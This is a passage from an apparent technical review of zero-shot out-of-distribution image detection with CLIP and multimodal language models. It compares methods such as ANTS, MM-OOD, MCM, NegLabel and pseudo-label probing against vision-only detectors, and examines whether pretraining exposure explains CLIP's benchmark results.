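1. ANTS computes the NegLabel score of the test images, sets aside those below 0.9, and keeps the lower-scoring half of them as probable OOD images.
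2. LLaVA describes each of these in fewer than eight words without using the ID name that CLIP predicted. One such description is "A boat on water under a cloudy sky." The sentences take the place of NegLabel's words and give a score $S_{\text{sent}}$.
3. ANTS finds the 8% of ID classes that CLIP predicts most often in the stream. LLaVA receives an image and its predicted class name and lists five classes that look similar to both. These labels give another score, $S_{\text{sim}}$.
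4. The final score is $\lambda S_{\text{sent}} + (1-\lambda) S_{\text{sim}}$.

Both scores use the NegLabel formula at a temperature of 0.01. If $a$ and $b$ are the averages of $S_{\text{sent}}$ and $S_{\text{sim}}$ over the probable OOD images, the weight is

$$\lambda = \frac{1-a}{(1-a)+(1-b)}$$

For example, $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.6$ give $\lambda = 0.67$, so the score that is better at rejecting the stored images gets more weight. Unlike EOE, this method doesn't require the user to specify in advance whether to expect near-OOD or far-OOD images.

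The next table shows how the parts affect FPR95 on the OpenOOD benchmark, with ImageNet-1k as the ID list.

| Version | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 68.18% | 27.34% |
| Sentences, without selecting probable OOD images | 74.48% | 43.87% |
| Sentences, with selection | 73.70% | 19.22% |
| Similar labels for all ID classes | 74.36% | 53.82% |
| Similar labels for the most-predicted classes | 63.11% | 23.44% |
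| Both scores, equal weights | 62.05% | 21.65% |
| Both scores, adaptive weight | 60.98% | 15.38% |

The language model's text helps only when ANTS chooses the right images and classes to give the model. Otherwise, both kinds of text do worse than words from a dictionary, presumably because much of the text describes ID images.

The rule for choosing classes, like OT-Detector's equal-mass rule, suits ImageNet's balanced validation set, where CLIP is probably assigning OOD images to any class it predicts unusually often. In an unbalanced collection, the most-predicted classes might just be the most common ones, and LLaVA would write lookalike labels that compete with them.

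On the usual ImageNet-1k benchmark, ANTS has an average AUROC of 97.75% and an average FPR95 of 11.20%. Its FPR95 on the contaminated sets (5.43% on SUN, 20.21% on Places and 18.52% on Textures) is again lower than a perfect detector could achieve. CoEvo has an average FPR95 of 10.22% without using a language model. On near-OOD images, ANTS improves on AdaNeg, whose FPR95 is 67.51%, but Hu and colleagues reached 52.86% by adjusting prototypes alone. The descriptions are therefore a useful source of negative text, but similar gains are possible without a model that can describe images.

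### MM-OOD and conversations over several rounds

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Also You Need*, build on EOE and keep its score, with $\beta = 0.25$. Their method, MM-OOD, changes only how it produces the outside labels, and treats near-OOD and far-OOD images differently.

For near-OOD images, the method picks the photograph from each ID class whose CLIP vector is closest to the class average. LLaVA-1.5-7B receives the photograph and the class name and proposes lookalikes from other domains, such as "gray wolf" for a husky. This step needs labeled ID images, so it isn't zero-shot, even though it involves no training.

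When Xu and colleagues tried the same approach on far-OOD images, the suggestions stayed too close to the ID photographs. The far-OOD branch therefore shows the model an image from outside the list:

1. GPT-4 groups the ID classes into broad categories.
2. LLaVA sketches candidate outside labels, and the method selects the one least like the category.
3. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, draws a picture of that label.
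4. LLaVA receives the picture along with the earlier text and writes the final labels.

The table gives average FPR95. Xu and colleagues reran MCM and EOE themselves.

| Test | MCM | EOE | MM-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 against ImageNet-20, both directions | 7.39% | 6.69% | 4.51% |
| Four narrow lists (birds, cars, food, pets), far-OOD | 5.84% | 1.65% | 1.43% |
| ImageNet-1k, far-OOD, 300 broad categories | no figure | 58.27% | 57.34% |

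The near-OOD result is good but not much better than that of NegLabel, which needs no ID images and averages 4.85% FPR95 on the same test in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. On the narrow lists, plain max-logit reaches 1.59%. With the bird list, replacing the generated labels with random WordNet words raised FPR95 only from 3.90% to 4.30%, so the generated pictures and extra rounds add little in that case.

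Xu and colleagues present the ImageNet-1k result as evidence that the method scales, because it beats their rerun of EOE by about a point. They leave out MCM, which reaches about 43% on this benchmark using only the class names. In its original experiments, EOE reached 30.09% with labels from GPT-3.5. The most likely cause of the weaker results is the text from the much smaller LLaVA model, but the experiments don't isolate its effect. At this scale, adding outside labels from a weak model appears to work worse than using the class names alone.

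### Long class lists, cost and wording

Kim and colleagues tested at most 200 class names, a fifth of ImageNet-1k's. Their prompt repeats the list several times and takes 5,350 tokens for InternVL2-76B, and the answer takes another 1,936 because it gives a number for every class. With 1,000 names, the prompt would grow to about 25,000 tokens and the answer to about 10,000, and the model would have more chances to omit or duplicate a class. CLIP could instead pick the ten closest names and the language model could consider only those, since an OOD image that is mistakenly accepted is usually matched to one of them. This would avoid most of the extra tokens, but it would also miss any ID image whose correct name CLIP ranks below tenth.

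Multimodal language models need far more computation per image than a CLIP score does. In the speed test in *ANTS*, LLaVA-1.5-7B took 72.55 milliseconds to write one short description, while CLIP took 2.59 milliseconds to process an image. A full table of confidences is more than a hundred times longer than such a description. The two stages of Reflexive Guidance together need only about 1.14 times as much computation as a single stage, because the model processes the image once and the first prompt is short.

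ANTS seems to avoid most of this added time, with a reported total of 2.84 milliseconds per image, against 2.61 for NegLabel. The reported average of 0.18 milliseconds for descriptions implies about one call per 400 images, or 150 in a run of 60,000. That is hard to reconcile with the 10,000 sentences the method uses, unless each call produces dozens of them. With a separate call for every sentence, the average would be about 12 milliseconds per image. MM-OOD adds no such time per image because it generates its labels once for each class list.

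Small changes to the prompt also matter. With InternVL2-76B, the rules and sample answers cut the number of faulty answers from 1,280 to 147 in the 4,170-image test. InternVL2-26B classified and detected better when the prompt listed the group of classes containing the right answer first, and worse than the baseline when that group came last or the order was random. Users can't put the right answer first without knowing it, and two users with the same list in different orders may get different results. The order doesn't affect CLIP scores, because CLIP encodes each name separately.

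All the direct-detection results above come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so they may not hold for current models. A short search found no such test of a model from 2025 or 2026. Newer models probably recognize more objects and follow answer formats more reliably, which would reduce unusable answers, but better recognition doesn't guarantee graded confidence scores. InternVL2-76B classified ID images about as accurately as GPT-4o, yet its confidences were nearly all-or-nothing. A useful new test would run current models on NINCO with all 1,000 ImageNet names, count refusals as rejections, and compare token probabilities with stated confidence.

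## Comparison with vision-only detectors

A zero-shot detector may outperform a vision-only one for reasons other than its use of text. Its image encoder may be stronger, the vision-only detector may use a poor score, or the OOD images may be easier for one detector. A fair comparison uses the same encoder and OOD images for both detectors. It also accounts for the information each has about the ID classes, which can be their names, unlabeled images or labeled images. Few published comparisons do all of this, and the uncontrolled differences often determine which detector performs better.

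### The same encoder, with and without labels

Ming and colleagues trained a linear probe with ImageNet labels on the frozen image features of the same CLIP models they used for MCM. They scored images by either the probe's maximum softmax probability (MSP) or its energy. The table gives averages over the four OOD sets of the ImageNet-1k benchmark.

| Detector | ID data used | FPR95, CLIP-B/16 | AUROC, CLIP-B/16 | FPR95, CLIP-L/14 | AUROC, CLIP-L/14 |
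|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | class names | 42.74% | 90.77% | 38.17% | 91.49% |
| Linear probe, MSP | labeled images | 59.89% | 82.04% | 53.71% | 85.68% |
| Linear probe, energy | labeled images | 35.92% | 92.26% | 29.42% | 93.50% |

With CLIP-B/16, the probe's FPR95 is 17 points higher than MCM's when the probe uses MSP and 7 points lower when it uses energy. The energy result is the fairer comparison, because MCM was the best of several zero-shot scores that Ming and colleagues tried. Another of those scores, max-logit, had an FPR95 of 69.08% on the same encoder. The choice of score changes FPR95 by about 25 points for both the probe and the zero-shot detector, but their FPR95s differ by only 7 points when each uses its best score.

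The probe also classifies more ID images correctly, 79.39% against 67.01%. A user who already has labeled images can therefore improve both detection and classification by training one. The gain in detection can disappear when there are few ID classes, where MCM already makes few errors. Fine-tuning on Food-101 raised accuracy from 86.3% to 92.5%, but the trained classifier's MSP had an AUROC of 99.5%, against 99.4% for MCM.

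Jiang and colleagues trained more of the network, fine-tuning the last two blocks of CLIP-B/16's image encoder together with a new classification layer. They then applied the established scores. NPOS, the best of their trained detectors, also learns from artificial outliers it generates during training.

| Detector | FPR95, iNaturalist | FPR95, average of SUN, Places and Textures | FPR95, all four |
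|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, MSP | 58.36% | 73.35% | 69.61% |
| Fine-tuned, nearest neighbor | 29.17% | 46.53% | 42.19% |
| Fine-tuned, energy | 26.12% | 44.48% | 39.89% |
| NPOS | 16.58% | 45.05% | 37.93% |
| MCM | 32.20% | 47.83% | 43.93% |
| NegLabel | 1.91% | 33.23% | 25.40% |

Like the trained detectors, MCM uses information only about the ID classes, and it performs slightly worse than three of the four. NegLabel is 12.5 points better than NPOS, but it also uses ten thousand words for things outside the ID classes. The comparison therefore shows the value of those additional words more than the value of using text.

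Part of NegLabel's lead also comes from errors in the benchmark. The contamination estimates given earlier imply that a perfect detector would average about 35% on SUN, Places and Textures. NegLabel averages 33.23%, so it rejects many images that do show an ImageNet class. Its lead on iNaturalist is more convincing.

Peng and colleagues list three methods that combine text with training by tuning prompts for CLIP. LoCoOp, which pushes the ID prompts away from background regions, has an FPR95 of 28.66% on the same benchmark. LAPT, which tunes prompts starting from NegLabel's words, has 23.40%, and NegPrompt has 23.01%. The zero-shot method of Peng and colleagues has 22.37%, so choosing better words improved on NegLabel by about as much as tuning did.

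### Mahalanobis distance on CLIP features

MCM uses text vectors as class prototypes, while the Mahalanobis score uses averages of image vectors, so comparing the two on the same encoder seems to test text against images directly. Ming and colleagues did this with CLIP-B on the ImageNet-1k benchmark and got an average AUROC of 90.77% for MCM and 73.14% for Mahalanobis.

Jiang and colleagues report an AUROC of only 61.50% for Mahalanobis on the same benchmark. Its FPR95 is 98.94%, worse than the 95% expected from random scoring. Peng and colleagues report identical numbers on every OOD set, so their table probably repeats the earlier result rather than confirming it. Both tables list Mahalanobis as zero-shot, although it needs labeled ID images.

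The cause of the 12-point gap is uncertain. Ming and colleagues took features from the encoder's penultimate layer and did not normalize them to unit length, because normalized vectors lie on a sphere, which a Gaussian fits badly. They note that normalizing first is also possible. A different choice of layer or normalization could plausibly explain the lower figure.

The plain Mahalanobis score may simply be a poor way to use CLIP's image features. Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared it with a variant called relative Mahalanobis distance. This variant also fits one Gaussian to all the ID images together, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, and subtracts the distance to it:

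$$S_{\text{RMD}} = -\min_c \left[(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c) - (z-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)\right]$$

The subtraction removes the effect of anything unusual about an image that is unrelated to its class. Suppose brightness is one direction in feature space, independent of the others and with the same mean in every class. A very dark photograph of a dog may lie six standard deviations out in this direction, which adds 36 to both its distance from the dog class and its distance from the overall mean. If the other directions add 10 and 30 respectively, the two distances are 46 and 66. An OOD image of normal brightness might have distances of 30 and 32. The plain score ranks the OOD image higher (−30 against −46), while the relative score ranks the dog higher (20 against 2). MCM does something similar when it subtracts the average cosine.

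Using the relative Mahalanobis distance instead of the plain one makes a large difference on real images. Adaloglou and colleagues compared the two on image features from ViT-G, a very large CLIP model trained on the LAION-2B web dataset. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the relative distance raised AUROC from 73.1% to 96.3%. With ImageNet-1k as ID and NINCO as OOD, it raised AUROC from 81.5% to 89.3%. The poor Mahalanobis results on CLIP are therefore weak evidence that text makes better prototypes than images do.

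Even the plain Mahalanobis score sometimes beats MCM. On Waterbirds, its FPR95 was 2.21%, compared with 5.87% for MCM. With only two class names, MCM has little information to use, whereas the Mahalanobis score measures how much an image resembles the training photographs of birds. On the near-OOD tests with ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20, however, the Mahalanobis score did badly, with FPR95 values of 78.32% and 43.03%.

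### Different encoders

Comparisons between CLIP and other encoders are common but harder to interpret, because the networks also differ in their pretraining data. Ming and colleagues compared MCM with two kinds of trained vision-only model. The first was MOS, a detector Huang and Li built on BiT, a pretrained convolutional network. For the second, they followed Fort and colleagues in fine-tuning a whole vision transformer (ViT). They used one pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million labeled images in about 21,000 classes. The table gives the FPR95 of each detector.

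| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOS | 9.28% | 40.63% | 49.54% | 60.43% | 39.97% |
| Fine-tuned ViT-B | 15.07% | 54.12% | 57.99% | 53.32% | 45.12% |
| Fine-tuned ViT-L | 15.74% | 52.34% | 55.14% | 51.38% | 43.65% |
| MCM, CLIP-B/16 | 30.91% | 37.59% | 44.69% | 57.77% | 42.74% |
| MCM, CLIP-L/14 | 28.38% | 29.00% | 35.42% | 59.88% | 38.17% |

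Ming and colleagues conclude from the averages that MCM beats fine-tuned ViTs of the same size. But on iNaturalist, every vision-only model has at most about half of MCM's error. MCM makes up for this with lower error on SUN and Places. The fine-tuned ViTs' error on Places is close to the 56.5% that a perfect detector would get. Their error on SUN is about twice the ideal 24.9%, so MCM's advantage there is probably partly real.

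Fine-tuning may also have weakened these vision-only models. For three models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, Adaloglou and colleagues compared a linear probe on frozen features with a version fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. They used the energy score for both, so only the training differs. The table gives AUROC.

| Encoder | NINCO, probe | NINCO, fine-tuned | ImageNet-O, probe | ImageNet-O, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
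| ConvNeXt-B | 95.4% | 88.8% | 94.9% | 85.8% |
| ViT-L | 95.2% | 91.3% | 95.3% | 92.1% |
| ResNet-50 with ViT-B | 95.9% | 92.9% | 95.8% | 92.1% |

Fine-tuning probably hurts because it trains the network only to separate the thousand ID classes, so the network can lose features that would distinguish other objects. The ConvNeXt-B probes also outperform the same kind of probe on CLIP ViT-G, which reached 90.4% on NINCO and 92.9% on ImageNet-O. Model size does not explain the difference, since ConvNeXt-B has 88 million parameters and ViT-G has 1,843 million.

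The ImageNet-21K models have a different advantage because their pretraining may have included labels for the OOD classes. The ImageNet-O images come from ImageNet-21K, and some of NINCO's classes may also be in it. A probe on such a model is vision-only, but the model was trained with labels for classes outside the ID list.

Encoders trained without labels or captions also do well. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) evaluates six kinds of pretrained encoder, including OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. Without tuning, DINOv2's features outperformed earlier detectors on the ImageNet-1k benchmark, and fine-tuning them on ImageNet-1k made detection worse on three of the four OOD sets. The paper attributes CLIP's weaker results to its captions, which describe an image as a whole and so don't train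 the encoder to keep fine detail. The four OOD sets are the usual far-OOD ones, so these results don't show whether DINOv2 keeps its lead on near-OOD images.

Adaloglou and colleagues measured how much the encoder alone affects detection. For 25 pretrained encoders, they scored each test image by its cosine similarity to the nearest ID training image, using no labels, text or further training. Among the CLIP models, detection performance correlated strongly with how accurately the same features classified ID images ($R^2$ of at least 0.92 on four benchmarks). On the ImageNet tests, ViT-G's features outperformed those of models trained with ImageNet labels. Comparing a large CLIP model with a small vision-only one therefore gives little evidence about the effect of text.

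### Pseudo-label probing

A user with class names and unlabeled ID images can train a vision-only detector without labeling anything. Adaloglou and colleagues call their method for this pseudo-label probing (PLP). It has three steps:

1. CLIP compares every ID training image with all the class names and gives the image the label that fits best.
2. A linear layer learns to predict these labels from CLIP's frozen image features.
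3. At test time, the detector applies the energy score or the relative Mahalanobis distance to the linear layer's outputs.

After training, the detector no longer needs the text encoder. PLP trains on ID images, so it is not zero-shot.

A classifier can learn useful information from CLIP's own guesses. One likely reason is that many photographs help set the weights for each class, so occasional wrong labels partly cancel out. The weights also come from image vectors, which avoids some of the mismatch between CLIP's image and text vectors. Training also makes the energy score usable, which it is not on CLIP's raw cosines.

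The ViT-G results all use the same encoder and OOD images, so they show how much each kind of ID data helps. The table gives AUROC, and its first two results columns use ImageNet-1k as the ID list.

| Detector | ID data used | NINCO | ImageNet-O | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | unlabeled images | 84.0% | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| MCM | class names | 83.4% | 88.1% | 94.2% |
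| PLP, energy | names and unlabeled images | 88.7% | 91.4% | 95.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | labeled images | 89.3% | 92.4% | 96.3% |
| Linear probe, energy | labeled images | 90.4% | 92.9% | 96.3% |

On the two ImageNet tests, using only the thousand class names works about as well as using only the 1.28 million unlabeled training images. PLP, which uses both, is clearly better than using either alone, and on NINCO it closes 5.3 of the 7 points between MCM and a probe trained on real labels. It closes less of the gap with the other encoders, 3.2 of 6.8 points with CLIP ViT-B and 1.9 of 6.8 with ViT-H, a model between ViT-L and ViT-G in size.

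Adaloglou and colleagues write that PLP outperforms MCM on all five of their ImageNet benchmarks. This is true with ViT-G, but PLP with ViT-B or ViT-L does worse than MCM on SUN. Their version of MCM is also weaker than the original. With ViT-B, its FPR95 on iNaturalist was 52.15%, compared with 30.91% in the experiments of Ming and colleagues. PLP with ViT-B has a lower AUROC than the original MCM on iNaturalist (93.36% against 94.61%) and SUN (88.69% against 92.57%), and is only 0.3 points ahead on Textures.

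They attribute the difference to Ming and colleagues' use of model weights from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and say those weights came from different training data. That is unlikely, since Ming and colleagues report similar results with the weights in OpenAI's own code, and Jiang and colleagues also got 32.20%. A different prompt or temperature may be the cause. PLP's advantage is therefore most believable for the largest encoders, where its gains over MCM are bigger.

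### Near-OOD and far-OOD images

The choice of OOD images can reverse the ranking of the two families. The next table compares detectors using CLIP ViT-B on a far-OOD set, iNaturalist, and a near-OOD set, NINCO. The first four rows come from Adaloglou and colleagues, and the NegLabel and NegRefine rows come from Ansari and colleagues.

| Detector | ID data used | FPR95, iNaturalist | FPR95, NINCO |
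|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | class names | 52.15% | 83.09% |
| PLP, energy | names and unlabeled images | 47.70% | 81.93% |
| Linear probe, energy | labeled images | 24.36% | 78.31% |
| Fine-tuned, MSP | labeled images | 36.80% | 63.70% |
| NegLabel | class names | 1.91% | 68.70% |
| NegRefine | class names | 1.47% | 61.96% |

On iNaturalist, outside words are far more useful than training labels. NegLabel beats even the ViT-G probe, whose FPR95 is 6.29%. On NINCO, the fine-tuned classifier does better than NegLabel and nearly as well as NegRefine, which uses a language model to clean its word list. A classifier trained on labeled photographs learns the small differences between similar classes, which probably also helps it detect an unfamiliar class. Outside words help less here because CLIP-B may not distinguish the right name from a similar ID name.

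Using a larger encoder reduces the error more than changing the detector does. With a probe and the energy score, FPR95 on NINCO falls from 78.31% with ViT-B to 67.05% with ViT-L, 55.39% with ViT-H and 49.35% with ViT-G. Learning from test images can have a similar effect. Hu and colleagues reached 50.60% with CLIP-B/16 by adjusting prototypes on the test stream, which is close to the probe's result with ViT-G, a model with more than twenty times as many parameters.

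The table also complicates the claim that probing beats fine-tuning. Adaloglou and colleagues report that probes on CLIP ViT-H have an average AUROC advantage of 7.3 points, but they use energy for the probes and MSP for the fine-tuned models. Ming and colleagues found that switching one probe from MSP to energy raised AUROC by 10 points, so the difference in scoring methods alone could explain the advantage. The comparison on the ImageNet-21K models is much better evidence because it uses energy throughout.

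Both families of detector can fail on deliberately altered images. Adaloglou and colleagues changed the pixels of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, which were OOD in this test, so that ViT-G gave each one nearly the same vector as a random CIFAR-100 image. AUROC fell from 94.2% to 49.5% for MCM and from 87.6% to 50.3% for the nearest-neighbor score, which uses only images. With smoother changes that are hard for people to see, both scores still had AUROCs below 56%. The attack changes the image vector, which all of these detectors use.

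### Labels, training and new class lists

The two families differ most in what the user has to supply and how much work a change to the class list causes.

| Detector | Needs from the user | Work before use | Adding a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | class names | encode the names | encode one more name |
| NegLabel | class names | a few minutes of mining | repeat the mining |
| PLP | names and unlabeled ID images | label the images with CLIP, train a linear layer | find images, relabel, retrain the layer |
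| Nearest neighbor | unlabeled ID images | encode and store the images | store images of the new class |
| Relative Mahalanobis | labeled ID images | compute means and covariances | compute a new mean, update the covariances |
| Linear probe | labeled ID images | train a linear layer | label images, retrain the layer |
| Fine-tuned encoder | labeled ID images | train part or all of the encoder | label images, train again |

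Training a probe takes little computation, because the encoder processes each training image only once. At the speeds Adaloglou and colleagues measured on one graphics card, encoding ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take about 15 minutes with ViT-B/16 and four and a half hours with ViT-G. Getting labeled images takes more work. ImageNet is already labeled, but a user who wants to recognize 200 kinds of machine part would have to collect and label photographs of each one.

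Zero-shot detectors are therefore the natural choice when the class list changes often or when no ID images exist yet. They also work well when the OOD images are very different from the listed classes and can be described in ordinary words. Someone who collects a few thousand unlabeled ID images to set the threshold could also use them for PLP or a nearest-neighbor score.

Trained detectors are better when the list of classes is stable and the classes are similar, especially if the user also needs accurate labels. They also work when class names describe the images poorly, as with the handwritten digits in Liznerski and colleagues' tests.

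## Whether exposure during pretraining explains CLIP's results

The OOD images in the ImageNet-1k benchmark show plants, scenes and textures. CLIP's 400 million captioned web images almost certainly include thousands of ferns, beaches and striped fabrics. A low error on the benchmark may therefore mean only that CLIP recognizes things from its pretraining data that are not among the ImageNet-1k classes. It might still fail to flag things that were absent from that data.

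This isn't a flaw under the label-list definition in Miyai and colleagues' survey. A detector that handles out-of-distribution images resembling its pretraining data may also cover the most common case in practice. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* that people can submit web images to a deployed application, and that such images will resemble the pretraining data more often as the pretraining set grows.

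The suspicion that pretraining exposure explains CLIP's results still matters to anyone who expects to encounter things absent from the pretraining data. Suppose a factory uses CLIP to sort photographs of a part by known defects. The operators would most want to detect a defect that nobody has photographed before. NegLabel's FPR95 of 1.91% on iNaturalist is little evidence that it could do so, because on that dataset it works by matching plants to plant names that CLIP learned in pretraining.

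### Four explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Exposure to the OOD classes | A class is easier to detect if it appeared more often in pretraining, even when ID accuracy stays the same |
| Language supervision | Given the same images, a model trained with captions detects better than one trained without them |
| Scale of the data | More training images improve detection, whatever they show |
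| Architecture | Given the same data, some kinds of network detect better than others |

Dataset size, exposure and captions overlap as explanations for CLIP's results. A larger web collection usually contains more examples of every class, so increasing dataset size also tends to increase exposure, and captions may determine how much a model learns from that exposure.

Exposure could also matter more for some scores than for others. MCM never uses the name of an OOD class, so exposure can help it only through the image encoder. For example, a model that had never seen a fern might place a photograph of one close to "broccoli", an ImageNet-1k class, leading MCM to accept it as in-distribution. NegLabel has the same problem and also needs a text encoder that represents the word "fern" well. If exposure explains CLIP's results, removing it should hurt methods with negative labels the most.

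### CLIP models from different training sources

Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, tested OOD detection in 51 zero-shot CLIP models, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, using MCM as the score. The ID classes came from ImageNet, and the OOD images came from the usual four sets and ImageNet-O. Some models were trained on OpenAI's own collection and the others on subsets of LAION, a public web collection, ranging from 80 million to 2 billion image-text pairs.

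Among models trained on data from the same source, those that classified ID images more accurately also detected OOD images better. The two sources formed separate trends, and at equal ID accuracy, the models trained on OpenAI's data were better detectors on three of the five OOD sets. The source affected detection more than the number of training pairs did. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), which appears to extend this study, reports the same pattern on additional OOD sets.

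These results suggest that scale and architecture do little for OOD detection beyond any help they give by making the model more accurate. The difference between the data sources could come from exposure, but it could equally come from better captions or cleaner images. Tu and colleagues didn't count how often the OOD classes occur in either collection, and outsiders can't count them in OpenAI's because it isn't public.

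Which pretraining data gives better detection also depends on the test. Miyai and colleagues trained linear probes on two CLIP-B/16 encoders, with CIFAR-100 as the ID list. The encoder trained on LAION-2B had an AUROC 5 to 12 points higher than OpenAI's on every OOD set, although the two were about equally accurate. These sets included iNaturalist, SUN and Places, and OpenAI's data must have given better results on at least one of those three in the MCM comparison. If one collection simply contained more of the OOD classes, we would expect it to give better results in both comparisons.

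### Pretraining on the OOD classes with labels

The contents of ImageNet-21K are known, so models pretrained on it allow a more direct test. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* evaluates 525 ImageNet-1k classifiers on OOD classes from ImageNet-21K that don't overlap with ImageNet-1k. For each classifier, it ranks the OOD classes by the classifier's average confidence on 150 images per class. It uses this ranking to build eleven groups of 1,000 classes, from the easiest for that classifier (level 0) to the hardest (level 10), and tests on 50 other images per class.

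Researchers measured the effect of pretraining by comparing pairs of otherwise identical models. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K improved detection. Up to difficulty level 3, it helped more than knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another's outputs, but distillation helped more at most of the harder levels.

A model pretrained on ImageNet-21K has seen these OOD classes with their labels, and probably the test images too, so the improvement is what we would expect if exposure helps detection. Distillation shows that detection can also improve without exposure, unless the teacher networks had seen the OOD classes. Exposure doesn't guarantee detection. The viceroy butterfly, which looks almost the same as ImageNet-1k's monarch, is an ImageNet-21K class, but it was in the hardest group for most or all of the classifiers.

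*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compares 54 models by their maximum softmax probability. Up to an ImageNet accuracy of about 75%, AUROC rises roughly in line with accuracy. Above that, AUROC varies much more on ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from ImageNet-21K, and jumps for some models with almost no change in accuracy. The paper attributes the jump to pretraining data that resembles the OOD images. The exposure hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the models also differ in other ways, such as architecture and the amount of pretraining data.

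Fine-tuned CLIP models show something similar. Tu and colleagues compared CLIP models fine-tuned directly on ImageNet-1k with others fine-tuned first on ImageNet-12K, a larger subset of the full ImageNet collection. The extra step improved detection on all five OOD sets without making the models more accurate.

All of this evidence is confounded, because pretraining on a larger ImageNet adds millions of labeled images along with the OOD classes. Pretraining a control model on equally many labeled images from classes unrelated to the OOD set would show how much of the improvement comes from the additional data alone.

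### Familiar images without labels

Miyai and colleagues tested exposure more directly. They call an OOD image "PT-OOD" (pre-trained OOD) if it resembles the pretraining data in appearance and class. Their encoders were pretrained on ImageNet-1k, with labels (supervised) or without (self-supervised). They trained a linear probe on the ID classes and scored images by maximum softmax probability. The PT-OOD images came from ImageNet's validation and test sets, which the encoders had not trained on, and the other OOD images were low-resolution scenes.

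The table shows the results for a small vision transformer with CIFAR-100 as the ID list. iBOT and DINO are self-supervised methods.

| Pretraining | ID accuracy | AUROC, unfamiliar (LSUN-R) | AUROC, familiar (ImageNet-30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 75.73% | 73.90% | 89.54% |
| iBOT | 78.45% | 79.66% | 55.51% |
| DINO | 76.49% | 78.19% | 56.62% |

The self-supervised encoders were better than the supervised one on unfamiliar images and close to chance on familiar ones. All three had seen the same images, so exposure alone can't explain the supervised encoder's high AUROC. Miyai and colleagues suggest that training with labels packs each class into a tight cluster, which keeps familiar OOD classes away from the regions the probe assigns to ID classes. Self-supervised training doesn't force images of a class together, so some familiar OOD images end up in those regions.

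The comparison between the last two columns is less reliable because they differ in image quality as well as familiarity. CIFAR images are tiny photographs enlarged to fit the encoder. The unfamiliar images are also low-resolution, but the familiar ones are sharp.

The self-supervised encoders do contain the information needed to detect familiar images. With Food-101, a set of ordinary photographs, as the ID dataset, a probe on the self-supervised encoder MoCo v2 had an AUROC of 68.66% on ImageNet-30, while the nearest-neighbor score on the same features had 99.77%. The failure therefore depends on the probe and its score as well as the pretraining.

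Miyai and colleagues ran the same kind of test on CLIP-B/16, again with a linear probe and CIFAR-100 as ID. They treat most natural photographs as familiar to CLIP. The table gives AUROC.

| OOD set | Supervised on ImageNet-1k | CLIP (OpenAI) | CLIP (LAION-2B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-30 | 93.42% | 68.04% | 73.54% |
| iNaturalist | 84.78% | 71.66% | 80.06% |
| Places | 81.75% | 61.41% | 73.34% |
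| SUN | 81.91% | 61.09% | 73.05% |

The supervised encoder has its largest lead on ImageNet-30, whose classes it learned with labels. But it also leads OpenAI's CLIP by 13 to 21 points on the plants and scenes, which CLIP has probably seen far more often, so greater exposure didn't help this CLIP detector.

The probe results don't settle whether exposure explains CLIP's zero-shot scores, because the probe uses no text. Maximum softmax probability is also a poor score for a CLIP probe, as Ming and colleagues showed by comparing it with energy. The results still show that familiar OOD images aren't automatically easy to detect, although the exposure hypothesis tends to assume they are.

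### Captions or images alone

Captions could act as loose labels and give CLIP some of the advantages of supervised training. Testing this requires two models trained on the same images, one with captions and one without. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two ViT-B/16 encoders from scratch for 20 epochs on the same 10 million web images. One used CLIP's method with the captions, and the other used DINO's method with images only. The table gives the linear-probe accuracy of each encoder.

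| Test set | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| Stanford Cars | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| CUB (bird species) | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flowers | 78.7% | 80.7% |

The two models were equally accurate on ImageNet, but the captions helped a great deal with car models and bird species. Liu and colleagues conclude that language supervision helps with fine-grained classes, although DINO was slightly better on flowers. Web captions may name car models more often than flower species, so the benefit of language may depend on what the captions mention.

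Liu and colleagues also looked for pairs of images that were similar according to one model but not the other. CLIP grouped images by the kind of object or by text visible in the picture, while DINO grouped them by color and style. A detector based on CLIP should be better than one based on DINO at distinguishing cars in the listed classes from other cars, and less likely to accept an image because of its colors. This is only a prediction, because they didn't test detection.

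The evidence from detection tests is mixed. In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, the best CLIP model, using its highest cosine similarity as the confidence score, had a better average AUROC than 96% of the other models. Among three ResNet-50 networks with different training, CLIP's was the best detector up to severity level 6 and then fell behind. Since the three have the same architecture, CLIP's lead at the lower levels must come from its training.

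The researchers also found that CLIP became a mediocre detector when they used a softmax or added a linear probe, and they take this as a sign that combining images and text is crucial. This is weak evidence, because a CLIP probe scored by energy and the image-only DINOv2 both do well on the usual benchmark.

CLIP's decline at the harder levels may come from overlap in class names, as in the monarch butterfly example. But each model has its own ranking of OOD classes, so CLIP's hardest groups may instead contain the classes it saw least often. Counting how often each class appears in the captions could help separate these explanations.

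### How often concepts appear in pretraining

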